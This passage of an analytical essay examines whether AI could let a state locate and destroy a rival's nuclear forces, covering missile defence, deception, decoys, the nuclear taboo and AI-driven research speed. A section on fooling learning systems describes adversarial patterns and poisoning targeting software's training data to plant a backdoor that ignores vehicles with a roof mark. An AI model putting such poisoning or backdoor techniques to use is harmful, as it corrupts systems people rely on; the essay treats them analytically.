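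The attacker's terminal defences would have to protect every large city, but the defender could concentrate its surviving warheads on a few. If each city had 20 interceptors, enough to fire two at each of ten warheads, the defender could aim 16 warheads at each of four cities. At least six would reach each of those cities unopposed. The defences would limit the damage very well by saving all the other cities, but the attacker would still lose four.

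Pimpale considers defence against a full arsenal implausible, but thinks that with enough help from AI, a layered system could stop nearly all of a few dozen surviving warheads. That is believable if the warheads come from scattered mobile launchers with poor decoys, but much less so if some come from a missile submarine.

### Ways around the defence

Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need three to five years to build such a defence, and accepts that nobody could disguise the interceptor fields or the satellites. The defender would therefore have time to respond.

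The target country's simplest response is to build more warheads and decoys, but only those on weapons that survive the first strike would help. Hypersonic gliders, which ride on a ballistic missile and then steer through the upper atmosphere, would also have to survive it. Midcourse interceptors can't easily predict a glider's path, but interceptors in orbit could still attack the rocket carrying it while the engines are firing. Gliders are also heavy, so Russia's Sarmat missile can carry only three Avangard gliders, compared with 16 ordinary warheads. Pimpale knows of no gliders on submarines, so at present an attack on silos could destroy many of them before launch. Weapons that briefly enter orbit and approach from an unexpected direction are similarly vulnerable, because the rockets they need are too big for trucks or submarines.

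Cruise missiles fly low enough to avoid defences built against ballistic missiles. But ordinary air defences can shoot them down, and the aircraft and submarines that carry them would have to survive and get close enough to fire. Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile is designed to use a nuclear engine, which in theory would let it fly almost anywhere from deep inside Russia.

Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel thousands of miles underwater to attack a coastal city. No missile defence could stop it. Pimpale rates it as the least credible of these threats because nobody has confirmed that it works, it can reach only coastal targets, and a first strike could sink most of the submarines that launch it. Winter-Levy takes it more seriously, as a sign that states could find ways to deliver nuclear weapons even if missile defence were perfect. States might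 also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory before a war. An attacker unwilling to accept any retaliation would have to rule out all these methods.

The defender could also attack the missile defence. It could fire at the radars nearest its own territory or use anti-satellite weapons to open a gap in the constellation. It might attack the first interceptors as they reached orbit, before there were enough of them to be useful. A nuclear explosion in space could blind several sensors at once. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the American system's tracking radars could not follow warheads behind it. A submarine that survived the first strike could explode one of its warheads in space and aim the rest at cities.

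## Whether an attacker could know the strike would work

Premise 7 is that the attacker could know in advance that the whole strike would succeed, which is different from being able to succeed. A state might be tracking every one of its rival's weapons but be unable to prove it, in which case a cautious leader would hold back. It might also believe it had found every weapon when it had missed several, and start a war it could not win. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly distinguishes technological progress from beliefs about that progress, and considers how the two together affect the risks states will take with AI in nuclear forces.

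In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines someone telling the American president that an AI knows "with 100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Lalwani asks whether the president would believe it, and whether he would be sure enough to attack. Even if the AI produced a map of 132 mobile launchers with a recent photograph of each, matching the best outside estimate of China's total, the president should still ask how the AI had ruled out the existence of another launcher.

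### Weapons that are missing from the data

Checking the 132 photographs would show how many of the AI's finds were real, but not how many launchers it had missed, because a missed launcher isn't in any of the photographs. The matching total is also weak evidence that the AI found every launcher, because the total would still match if five of the 132 were decoys and five real launchers were somewhere else.

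Statisticians can sometimes estimate what a search has missed by comparing two independent searches. Biologists count fish this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing what share of the next catch carries marks. Suppose satellites find 120 launchers, intercepted radio signals reveal 110, and 100 are on both lists. The satellites found 100 of the 110 launchers that the signals revealed, or 91 per cent. If they also found 91 per cent of all launchers, the total is 132. The two lists together contain 130, so about two launchers are on neither list.

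This estimate works only if hiding from one sensor doesn't make a launcher more likely to escape the other. A defender can easily break that assumption. If China also kept ten launchers in a tunnel with their radios off, neither sensor's list would change and the estimate would still be 132, but the attacker would have missed 12 launchers.

Sources can also agree because of deception. In 1944 Germany had several agents in Britain whose reports supported one another, but Britain controlled nearly all of these agents. The Allies persuaded German commanders to expect the main invasion of France at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy.

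An attacker's best evidence would probably come from the defender's own records, obtained through a spy or a hacked computer, because the records could list weapons that no sensor had seen. AI's progress in hacking makes getting them more plausible than it used to be. But the defender could plant a false list, and the attacker couldn't tell from an accurate one where the launchers would be the next day.

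The Cuban missile crisis shows how much an attacker can miss. On 21 October 1962 General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy that an air strike could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles. The Soviet Union had also brought almost a hundred short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba, and Robert McNamara said he learned of their warheads only decades later. American aircraft had been photographing the island intensively, and it is much smaller than Russia or China.

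### Testing a strike that nobody can rehearse

The attacker could test its AI on targets whose positions it already knew, such as its own hidden submarines or trucks built to resemble the enemy's launchers. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its owner can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

An attacker that needs to destroy every weapon in a force of 300 can miss no more than about one in 2,850. To show that its system was that good, it would need about 8,500 successful tests in a row. An attacker that would accept 20 surviving weapons can miss one in 19, so it would need only about 55 successful tests in a row, which is quite feasible. However, these tests would cover only the hiding methods that the attacker had thought of. A thousand successes against netting and tunnels would be very weak evidence that the system could find a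 launcher disguised as a lorry.

An attacker could test each part of the strike and still doubt that the whole would work. Suppose success requires five things to work, and the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them work is only 77 per cent. Some failures would appear only when everything happened at once. The first explosions, for example, might disrupt radio links that later parts of the attack depended on. No country has set off hundreds of nuclear weapons together, and a full rehearsal of the preparations would alarm the target and put the surprise at risk.

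AI could help an attacker test its plan by simulating the strike millions of times with different weather, delays and breakdowns. That should expose many flaws, but every run would depend on the same assumptions the simulation's builders made about how the enemy hides its weapons. If those assumptions were wrong, more runs would increase the attacker's confidence without correcting the error.

### Geist's case for the hider

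The fullest argument that AI will not give attackers this certainty is in Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Military leaders have long predicted that computers would let them see the whole battlefield. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. At the end of that period, Israel claimed to have destroyed about half of Iran's launchers, which suggests that the prediction had not come true.

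Geist thinks such predictions fail for two reasons that faster computers won't remove, according to *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book (Lin 2025). One is that information may be false. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy deceives. That theory can't come from the reports alone, because they may be part of the deception. More sensors help only if the analyst already knows how far to trust each one.

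The other is that some of the calculations may be too hard. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 similar trucks, loses them under cloud and photographs 20 trucks again an hour later. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the first set with the second. A method from the 1950s quickly finds the best match without trying them all. But the software may have to compare three or more sets together, for instance to check that each truck's speed is plausible across all of them, and the method doesn't work for that.

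The problem has become NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most experts think none exists. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, a 2026 RAND report co-written by Geist makes the same point about combining data from many sensors.

Lin points out that this argument concerns the worst cases, and that the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. Lin adds that a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer in far less time. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI can do, because its results mainly describe perfectly general methods applied to ever larger problems. On the podcast, Winter-Levy mentions Geist's view that some of these problems may be intractable even for extremely advanced AI, but hesitates to go that far.

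The critics are probably right that complexity theory can't rule out a successful search for 132 particular launchers. But a defender can make the problem harder, for example by sending launchers and lorries through the same junctions under cloud, so the attacker can't count on easy cases. Approximate answers are also less useful here than in most planning, because an attacker who has tracked 98 per cent of the launchers correctly still doesn't know where two or three of them are.

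Even a computer that solved the problem perfectly could reach a false conclusion, because it would select the explanation that best fits the data, and a good deception makes a false explanation fit best. Geist's argument about unreliable information therefore seems much stronger than the one about computation.

### How to fool a learning system

Image-recognition software learns which patterns of pixels go with which labels, and these may not be the patterns that people notice. An adversarial example exploits this with small, calculated changes to an object or picture that push the software towards the wrong label but would hardly mislead a person. In 2017 a group of MIT students made a plastic turtle with a shell pattern that led one of Google's image classifiers to label it a rifle from almost every angle. A defender could try to use paint and coatings in the same way to make the attacker's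 software label a launcher as a fuel tanker.

Such a pattern is easiest to design with a copy of the attacker's software, which the defender is unlikely to have. Patterns that fool one system often fool others, but the defender couldn't be sure that its own would work. The pattern would also have to work despite dust and changing light, and radar and heat sensors might detect the launcher anyway.

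An intruder could poison the software's training data by adding mislabelled pictures that teach the software to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. The attacker could not be sure its tests had ruled out such a backdoor, because the software would fail only on vehicles with the mark, which might never appear in the tests. A defender can also poison the data without hacking anything. If its launchers always travel with the same escort vehicle in peacetime, the software may learn to look for the escort, which the defender can leave behind in a crisis.

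AI can also design decoys. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe a technique in which one program generates fakes and another tries to spot them, and each improves against the other. People have used it to create photographs of imaginary faces, but it could also produce realistic radar or radio signatures of military equipment. It can also create scenes that look normal at first glance but contain nothing that a person or a machine can identify. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a military could create the same confusion on the ground with decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment.

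They call software that plans all this a "fog of war machine". It would decide where to put decoys, when to move under gaps in satellite coverage, and which real weapons to reveal to make the false picture more convincing. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of Geist's book, describes a related idea called engineered multistability, in which the defender makes the same sensor readings fit several reasonable explanations so that the attacker can't confirm any of them. Decoys at sea and on land would then draw fire and also make the attacker doubt its whole picture.

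China's military is training for this kind of deception. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of troops and units. The other side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys, gave away its own positions and lost more than half of its firing units. Chinese military writers also recommend attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. An American attacker should therefore expect China to try to hide its nuclear missiles this way, but the exercise doesn't show that it could, because it involved artillery and the account of the trick came from the commander who had used it.

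### Will better software see through the tricks?

The main counter-argument comes from Press, who expects AI to become harder to fool because machine learning is above all a way of finding "subtle patterns amidst a sea of noise". The range of sensors is also growing. Some instruments can identify vapours leaking from a building, and some satellites can reveal underground facilities. A decoy that looks right to a camera may therefore still be exposed by its chemicals or heat.

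Geist and Blumenthal reply that the defender has better data. It can photograph its own launchers from every angle and in every season, and it knows which are decoys. The attacker has to learn from distant and incomplete observations, some of which the defender has staged. Lin adds that the defender can test its countermeasures against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what they are. The defender's advantage is incomplete, since it doesn't know everything about the attacker's sensors either. According to Press, even people who are sceptical of AI's ability to find weapons accept that it will make the operators of nuclear forces less confident that their forces would survive.

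Press is probably right that AI will raise the share of weapons that an attacker can find, at least against defenders that don't change their habits. Geist has the better argument about how certain the attacker could be. If software improves from finding 90 per cent of launchers to finding 99 per cent, it misses a tenth as many, but the attacker still can't tell which ones it missed or be sure that the true figure isn't 95 per cent. This uncertainty is decisive for a leader unwilling to accept any retaliation, but less serious for one who would accept 20 warheads or who is attacking a small country that spies have thoroughly penetrated.

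A leader might also believe the AI without good reason. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Shanahan also warns that using AI throughout nuclear command could create false confidence in what leaders are told. Misplaced confidence would make a disastrous war more likely, but it wouldn't make premise 7 true.

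### What the American monopoly shows

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. This restraint is evidence that a state may decline to use a huge military advantage.

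But the advantage was smaller than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, and a team of about 40 people needed two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them in 1948. Planners depended partly on old maps and captured German aerial photographs for targets deep inside the Soviet Union.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people, but concluded that the bombing would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. An American president may have decided against such a war simply because he expected it to go badly.

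NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected a preventive war on both grounds. It judged that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union give in, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. We can't tell from the record which reason would have mattered more if the attack had been sure to work. The American nuclear monopoly is also an imperfect precedent because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, so American planners didn't have to be certain of finding a hidden arsenal.

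The end of the monopoly is more informative about premise 7. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953, four years later than it did. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test on paper filters, but some senior officials did not believe the result until they saw further intelligence. If physical samples did not persuade those officials, an AI's claim to have found every hidden missile should meet at least as much doubt.

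*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the United States would have been strongly tempted to attack if it had acquired working intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still depended on bombers. The United States was in a somewhat similar position during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when new satellite photographs were showing that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, studied a small surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear force. He thought it would probably succeed, but could not rule out that a few surviving weapons would kill millions of Americans. Kennedy did not pursue the idea. Compared with the American nuclear monopoly, this is better evidence that doubt can restrain a leader with a real chance of success, though it is only one case and Kennedy had other reasons to avoid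 war.

### The nuclear taboo

The nuclear taboo might make a leader hold back even from a strike that was likely to work. Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist most associated with the term, argues that since 1945 people have come to see using nuclear weapons as unacceptable, not merely unwise. Truman seems to have felt this by 1948, when he told advisers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

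American opinion surveys provide only limited evidence for the taboo. In 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, while by 2015 only 56 per cent thought it had been justified, which suggests that attitudes have hardened against nuclear weapons. But in an experiment published in 2013, Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how the United States should destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. Only about a fifth preferred nuclear weapons when nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to work, but about half did when nuclear weapons had a 90 per cent chance of success and conventional ones had 45 per cent.

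Sagan and Valentino later asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States could either invade and lose 20,000 soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill two million. In a replication by Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, most Americans said when asked directly that deliberately targeting civilians was wrong. People can evidently believe this and still choose the bomb to avoid losing their own soldiers.

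These surveys are only a rough guide to whether a president would order a disarming strike, because respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their choice. The surveys also described a terrorist threat or a war that Iran had started, and a surprise attack on Russia or China in peacetime would be much harder to justify. Still, respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when those weapons worked better than the alternative. That fits Pimpale's argument that accurate, low-yield strikes with few civilian deaths could weaken the taboo. If AI made a disarming strike reliable, the taboo would probably offer less protection than it appears to today.

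### A leader who expects war anyway

A leader who thinks the enemy is about to attack may not need much certainty. As in the earlier comparison between striking and waiting, let p be the probability that the enemy will launch everything if the leader waits. Let q be the probability that striking first would prevent all retaliation. Suppose that a failed strike would bring the same harm as being attacked, and that the leader cares only about harm to their own country. Striking first then does less expected harm when:

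q > 1 − p

If the leader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of being attacked, a strike has to be more than 99 per cent likely to work to look better than waiting. If the leader thinks the chance is 30 per cent, 71 per cent is enough. In that second case, if even a failed strike would halve the enemy's retaliation, anything above 40 per cent is enough.

Leaders have taken gambles like this before. In 1941 the American oil embargo left Japan with perhaps two years' supply of oil. Japan's leaders attacked the United States because they thought waiting would only make their position worse, although several of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

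The calculation depends heavily on p, which the leader can't know either. An estimate might come from intelligence about the enemy's preparations, but precautions are easy to mistake for preparations to attack. It might also come from the same AI used to locate the weapons, so one error could exaggerate both the danger from the enemy and the safety of the strike. The formula also leaves out the value of waiting when a crisis could still end peacefully and a nuclear attack can't be undone.

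A frightened leader might therefore start a nuclear war without the knowledge that premise 7 requires. But a winnable war must also be worth starting against an enemy that isn't about to fire. In that case p is close to zero, so q has to be close to 100 per cent.

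## Whether a sudden lead in AI could outrun every countermeasure

Many objections to the earlier premises assume that the defender has time to respond by making its submarines quieter, hanging netting over its roads, adding decoys to its missiles or sending its orders by older radios. Premise 8 is that an attacker with a large enough lead in AI could strike before the defender had done any of this.

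Strategists call such an opening a window of vulnerability, a period in which one side's new capability has outrun the other side's countermeasures. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it depends on two speeds: how fast AI progress turns into military advantage, and how fast the threatened state adapts. Counting from the day the attacker starts work:

length of the window = time until the defender notices + time it then needs to respond − time until the attacker's system works

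Suppose an attacker needs four years to put interceptors in orbit. Its rival notices the launches after one year and needs two more to add decoys. The decoys are ready a year before the interceptors, so no window opens. Now suppose the advance is software that works after three months. If the rival finds out at the end of the first year and needs three more months to respond, the window lasts a year.

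### From automated research to a disarming strike

The argument for premise 8 starts with AI taking over most research and engineering. The country with the best AI then gets better sensors, interceptors and missiles cheaply. Its rival still pays the old prices, so each new weapon costs the rival more than it costs the leader to counter. Eventually the rival can no longer keep up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps only months, would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on land, and robot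 factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the American-led coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. But the coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed a single Scud launcher, so a lead large enough to win tank battles may still not be enough to find hidden mobile launchers.

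The drones have a similar problem. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tiny drones that block launch mechanisms with small explosions would probably miss some weapons, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads.

Pimpale's more careful version does not need superintelligence or new physics. Radar satellites, orbiting interceptors and accurate missiles all rest on known technology, but they have been too expensive for anyone to build enough of them. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. In a longer essay, Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038 and estimates that a state could go from a sufficient lead in AI to a disarming capability in two to five years, though only the United States and China could plausibly try.

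### How soon research could speed up

Pimpale's assumptions about AI itself already look too cautious. In the longer essay, Pimpale expects AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

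Forecasters still differ a lot. The AI Futures Project tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. By November, the group's latest update reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

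If the earlier forecasts are right and Pimpale's two to five years of building follow, the danger could come around 2030. On Erdil's median, it would come in the 2040s. But these dates are mostly about software and AI research, where computers can run many of the experiments, while a new sonar has to be tested at sea.

*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, reports that experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science in general. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by making better predictions from wrong theories, which would keep those theories in use. Few measurements exist to settle the disagreement.

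Pruet and colleagues also consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. The world would have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first patrol, and navies can't redesign their submarines fast enough to keep up.

The effects of a century's worth of progress are harder to predict. A magnetic sensor would still have to be a thousand times more sensitive to detect a submarine ten times as far away. Faster research would bring engineers to such limits sooner but wouldn't change them. A country may also be able to change its submarines' patrols and decoys much faster than their hulls.

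Testing and building also slow the attacker down. Pimpale accepts that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part took. If a weapon takes six years to design and four to test and build, designing it ten times faster cuts the total from ten years to 4.6, and designing it instantly cuts the total to four.

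### How much of the price is thinking

The same law applies to money. If t is the share of the cost that goes on thinking, and AI makes thinking s times cheaper, then:

remaining cost = (1 − t) + t / s

Pimpale estimates that share from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development is 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and most of it pays engineers. Another 21 or 22 per cent goes on finance, legal work, compliance and sales, which is nearly all office work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent covers making and launching the products, including welding, assembly and materials, but also some engineering.

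If all research and office work counts as thinking and nothing else does, t is between about 49 and 69 per cent. The table shows how much cheaper the product would get.

| Share of cost that is thinking | If AI makes thinking 10 times cheaper | If thinking becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.8 times cheaper | 2 times |
| 69% | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

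So the accounts alone support only a two- or threefold cut in costs. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove 68 to 80 per cent of the cost of making and launching things.

Pimpale replies that the price of a bought-in part also goes largely towards mental work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. The rest is mostly design and testing, spread over very few sales. Military products also require extra paperwork, and their makers pay more for staff with security clearances.

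That argument is good for things that companies make in small numbers, but weaker for things they make by the thousand. If an interceptor costs $10 billion to design, the design adds $100 million to the price of each when the attacker buys 100, but only $100,000 when it buys 100,000, and most of that saving comes from volume. Pimpale suspects that a company like SpaceX could already build the current American interceptor for about a quarter of the price without any help from AI. A rival could make the same kind of savings, and Pimpale thinks China has the stronger industrial base.

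The cost of silos also limits how much AI could save on interceptors. Pimpale estimates that AI would cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to $3 million, but its silo would still cost about $21 million, because that money pays for manual labour and materials. The combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold reduction. Putting ten interceptors in each silo would lower the cost to about $5 million per interceptor, if someone can design a silo that holds ten for the same price.

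Orbiting interceptors depend heavily on cheap, frequent rocket launches. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would weigh about a tonne each. Launching them would cost $160 billion at today's price of about $1,600 per kilogram, or $10 billion at the $100 per kilogram that Pimpale hopes for from reusable rockets. If each rocket carried 100 tonnes, it would take 1,000 launches to put them all in orbit. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so replacing them would take another 200 launches every year.

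The robot factories Aschenbrenner describes would get around much of this, since robots could do the welding and build more robots. Then it would no longer matter how much of the cost comes from thinking. But factories on that scale would take time to build and would be obvious to everyone.

### When the cost-exchange ratio turns

Pimpale illustrates the reversal of the cost-exchange ratio with an interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the enemy's missile still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile.

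Decoys could undo even the hundredfold fall. If a defender's missile carries one warhead and nine balloons that look the same, and the attacker fires two interceptors at each object, stopping the missile takes 20 interceptors, which cost $2 million. The balloons cost the defender very little. If software could reject 90 per cent of them, the attacker's bill would drop to about $380,000 and the cost ratio would favour the attacker again. Much therefore depends on whether AI can tell a balloon from a warhead, which depends partly on what the defender lets the attacker's sensors detect.

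Several modest improvements could still add up. On the American Physical Society's figures, a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the enemy's missiles would cut the cost-exchange ratio for orbiting interceptors from about 1,000 to one to about 50 to one. Cheaper launches and satellites might cut it to five to one. Another tenfold saving from AI would make the ratio one to two, giving the attacker the cost advantage.

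This calculation is probably optimistic, because the savings from cheap launches and from AI overlap, and the attacker also has to pay for the first strike. It also fails for a submarine at sea that the first strike can't find. But it shows why the long record of failure in missile defence is only moderate evidence about a state that strikes first and has much better AI.

### What the rival would see

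A window is much more likely to open if the defender doesn't know that it needs to respond.

| What AI improves | Would the rival notice? | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of data it already holds | Probably not | Whatever its sensors never recorded |
| Break-ins to command networks | Only by discovering one | Older links and the lack of a safe rehearsal |
| Missile guidance | Partly, from flight tests | The defender's warning time |
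| Radar satellites | Yes, but perhaps not their purpose | Netting, tunnels and decoys |
| Interceptors on land and in orbit | Yes, years in advance | Decoys, salvos and extra warheads |

Better analysis is the most worrying of these. Winter-Levy pointed out on the podcast that a state could use AI on intelligence it already collects, and other states might not notice the change. Suppose the United States has ten years of satellite pictures of China's missile brigades and signals intercepted from them, far more than its analysts have studied. New software might search it all in a week and list the garrisons, warhead stores and tunnels the brigades use.

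AI could not locate a launcher while no sensor was observing it, and a camera that passes every four hours leaves long gaps. Those gaps protect launchers that are already on the move, but not launchers in a garrison. An invisible window is therefore most plausible for a surprise attack on China in peacetime, when the launchers are parked and most of the warheads are in storage. The attacker would still have to deal with any Chinese submarines at sea.

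The rival may not know how good the attacker's AI is. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that American aircraft could collect dust from the first Soviet atomic test, but a country that reaches superintelligence may leave nothing to collect. Pruet and colleagues similarly ask whether AI will make important discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders can observe almost nothing. The attacker could also build military systems in the open and lie about their purpose. Pimpale suggests it could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre, or turn a network of communications satellites into a radar.

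A military would still have to build a secret discovery into its war plans. Winter-Levy expects testing, writing doctrine and getting through the bureaucracy to take much longer than the breakthrough itself, particularly for an attack with thousands of steps and no room for error. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that how well the military assimilates AI matters more than the technology, because a military can't benefit from technology it can't absorb. Electricity, for example, took decades to change how factories worked.

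This delay helps the defender only if the defender acts faster than the attacker, and a threatened government may not notice the danger in time. The Soviet Union was slow to understand how well the US Navy could follow its submarines, and the resulting US advantage seems to have lasted for years.

### Cheap answers from a state that is behind

A defender needs to keep enough weapons out of the attacker's reach, which doesn't require matching the attacker's AI. Many of the ways to do this are decades old. Lalwani's examples include covering roads with netting, and Winter-Levy's include driving launchers faster. Goldstein and Salib, replying to Aschenbrenner, add that nuclear weapons are primitive by modern standards. The first ones contained no computers, and a missile can work with electronics that a 1950s engineer would recognise.

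Pimpale describes how a contest between finding and hiding mobile launchers might go. The attacker builds radar and camera satellites. The defender spends weeks or months covering remote government roads with tunnels of metal mesh and cloth, which hide the launchers from both. The attacker then launches satellites with lasers that detect engine exhaust leaking through the cloth. The defender seals the tunnels and cleans the exhaust, or switches to electric vehicles that draw power from a rail.

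Pimpale reasonably counts this as costly for the defender, who ends up with something like the expensive missile tunnels that the United States considered and abandoned around 1980. But the defender still has its launchers, and Pimpale accepts that many would plausibly survive even a mass strike. In the first round, the defender also responds faster than the attacker can build, since satellites take years and netting takes weeks. The later rounds are riskier, because a satellite that detects exhaust may look just like one that monitors air pollution, and sealing the tunnels would be a much bigger job than hanging the cloth.

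States can also prepare before they know what the threat will be. China dug some 320 new silos in the early 2020s without being prompted by a lead in AI, and each silo is another target for an attacker. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that China is on course to expand from about 600 warheads to 1,500 by 2035, and that Russia is building weapons designed to get around missile defences. These programmes are already under way, so an attacker in the mid-2030s would face larger and more varied forces than today's.

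Pimpale thinks a build-up like this would work at first and then fail, because the leader's costs would keep falling and the defender's would not. This is true of some measures but not of silos. Their cost is mostly labour and materials, so a lead in AI doesn't make the attacker's silos much cheaper than the defender's. Extra warheads are still a poor investment if they sit in silos the attacker can destroy. Extra decoys, hiding places and submarines are better because they make the search harder as well as longer.

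As a last resort, a state that could no longer deliver its weapons might threaten to explode them at home. Pimpale considers bombs salted with cobalt, whose fallout stays dangerous for years, and estimates that they might kill tens of thousands to millions of people in the attacking country. Most of the fallout would land on the country that set them off, and a first strike could destroy the bombs beforehand. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten the world with nuclear winter. That seems unlikely to work, since a remote place has little to burn. Either threat would be hard to believe, though an attacker might not want to test it.

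### How long the lead would have to last

In 2026 Pimpale put the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. That lead could be worth more if AI speeds up research. If research ran ten times faster, seven months of it would equal almost six years at today's pace.

The leader would have trouble using a short lead, however. Suppose it needs four years to build its satellites and interceptors, and its rival has equally good AI after seven months. The rival then has almost three and a half years to work on countermeasures before the system is ready. A short lead is dangerous only if the leader can turn it into a weapon within months or use it to stop the rival from catching up.

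Pimpale gives two reasons to expect longer leads. AI companies now stay close together partly because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, and governments may put a stop to that. Better AI also helps to build the next AI, so a lead could grow by itself. But Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal the leading American algorithms, or even the finished models, which would seriously weaken the claim that one side will hold a decisive lead for long. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that advantages in the contest between hiding and finding will be brief, and hard to measure while they last.

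*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes from this that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, and that their value depends on whether the state can use that time. China probably can, because it has its own AI industry. As long as the United States is unsure that a strike would succeed, China can strengthen its forces, which makes the United States less sure and gives China more time. Russia has almost no AI industry, so the time is much less useful to it unless China helps. The smaller nuclear states are in an even worse position.

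That reasoning is convincing about China, but the essay's case against Russia is partly economic. It describes a country that falls so far behind that it collapses or gives way, as the Soviet Union did. The United States could outlast Russia in this way without ever being able to win a nuclear war against it. But a very poor Russia might also stop maintaining its submarines, which would make a disarming strike easier without any advance in AI.

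### Methods nobody has foreseen

All of this assumes that AI improves on known methods. Aschenbrenner also expects entirely new ones, and mentions remotely deactivating every nuclear weapon. Goldstein and Salib answer that the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate it, but the second most common is to imagine an AI that can do anything.

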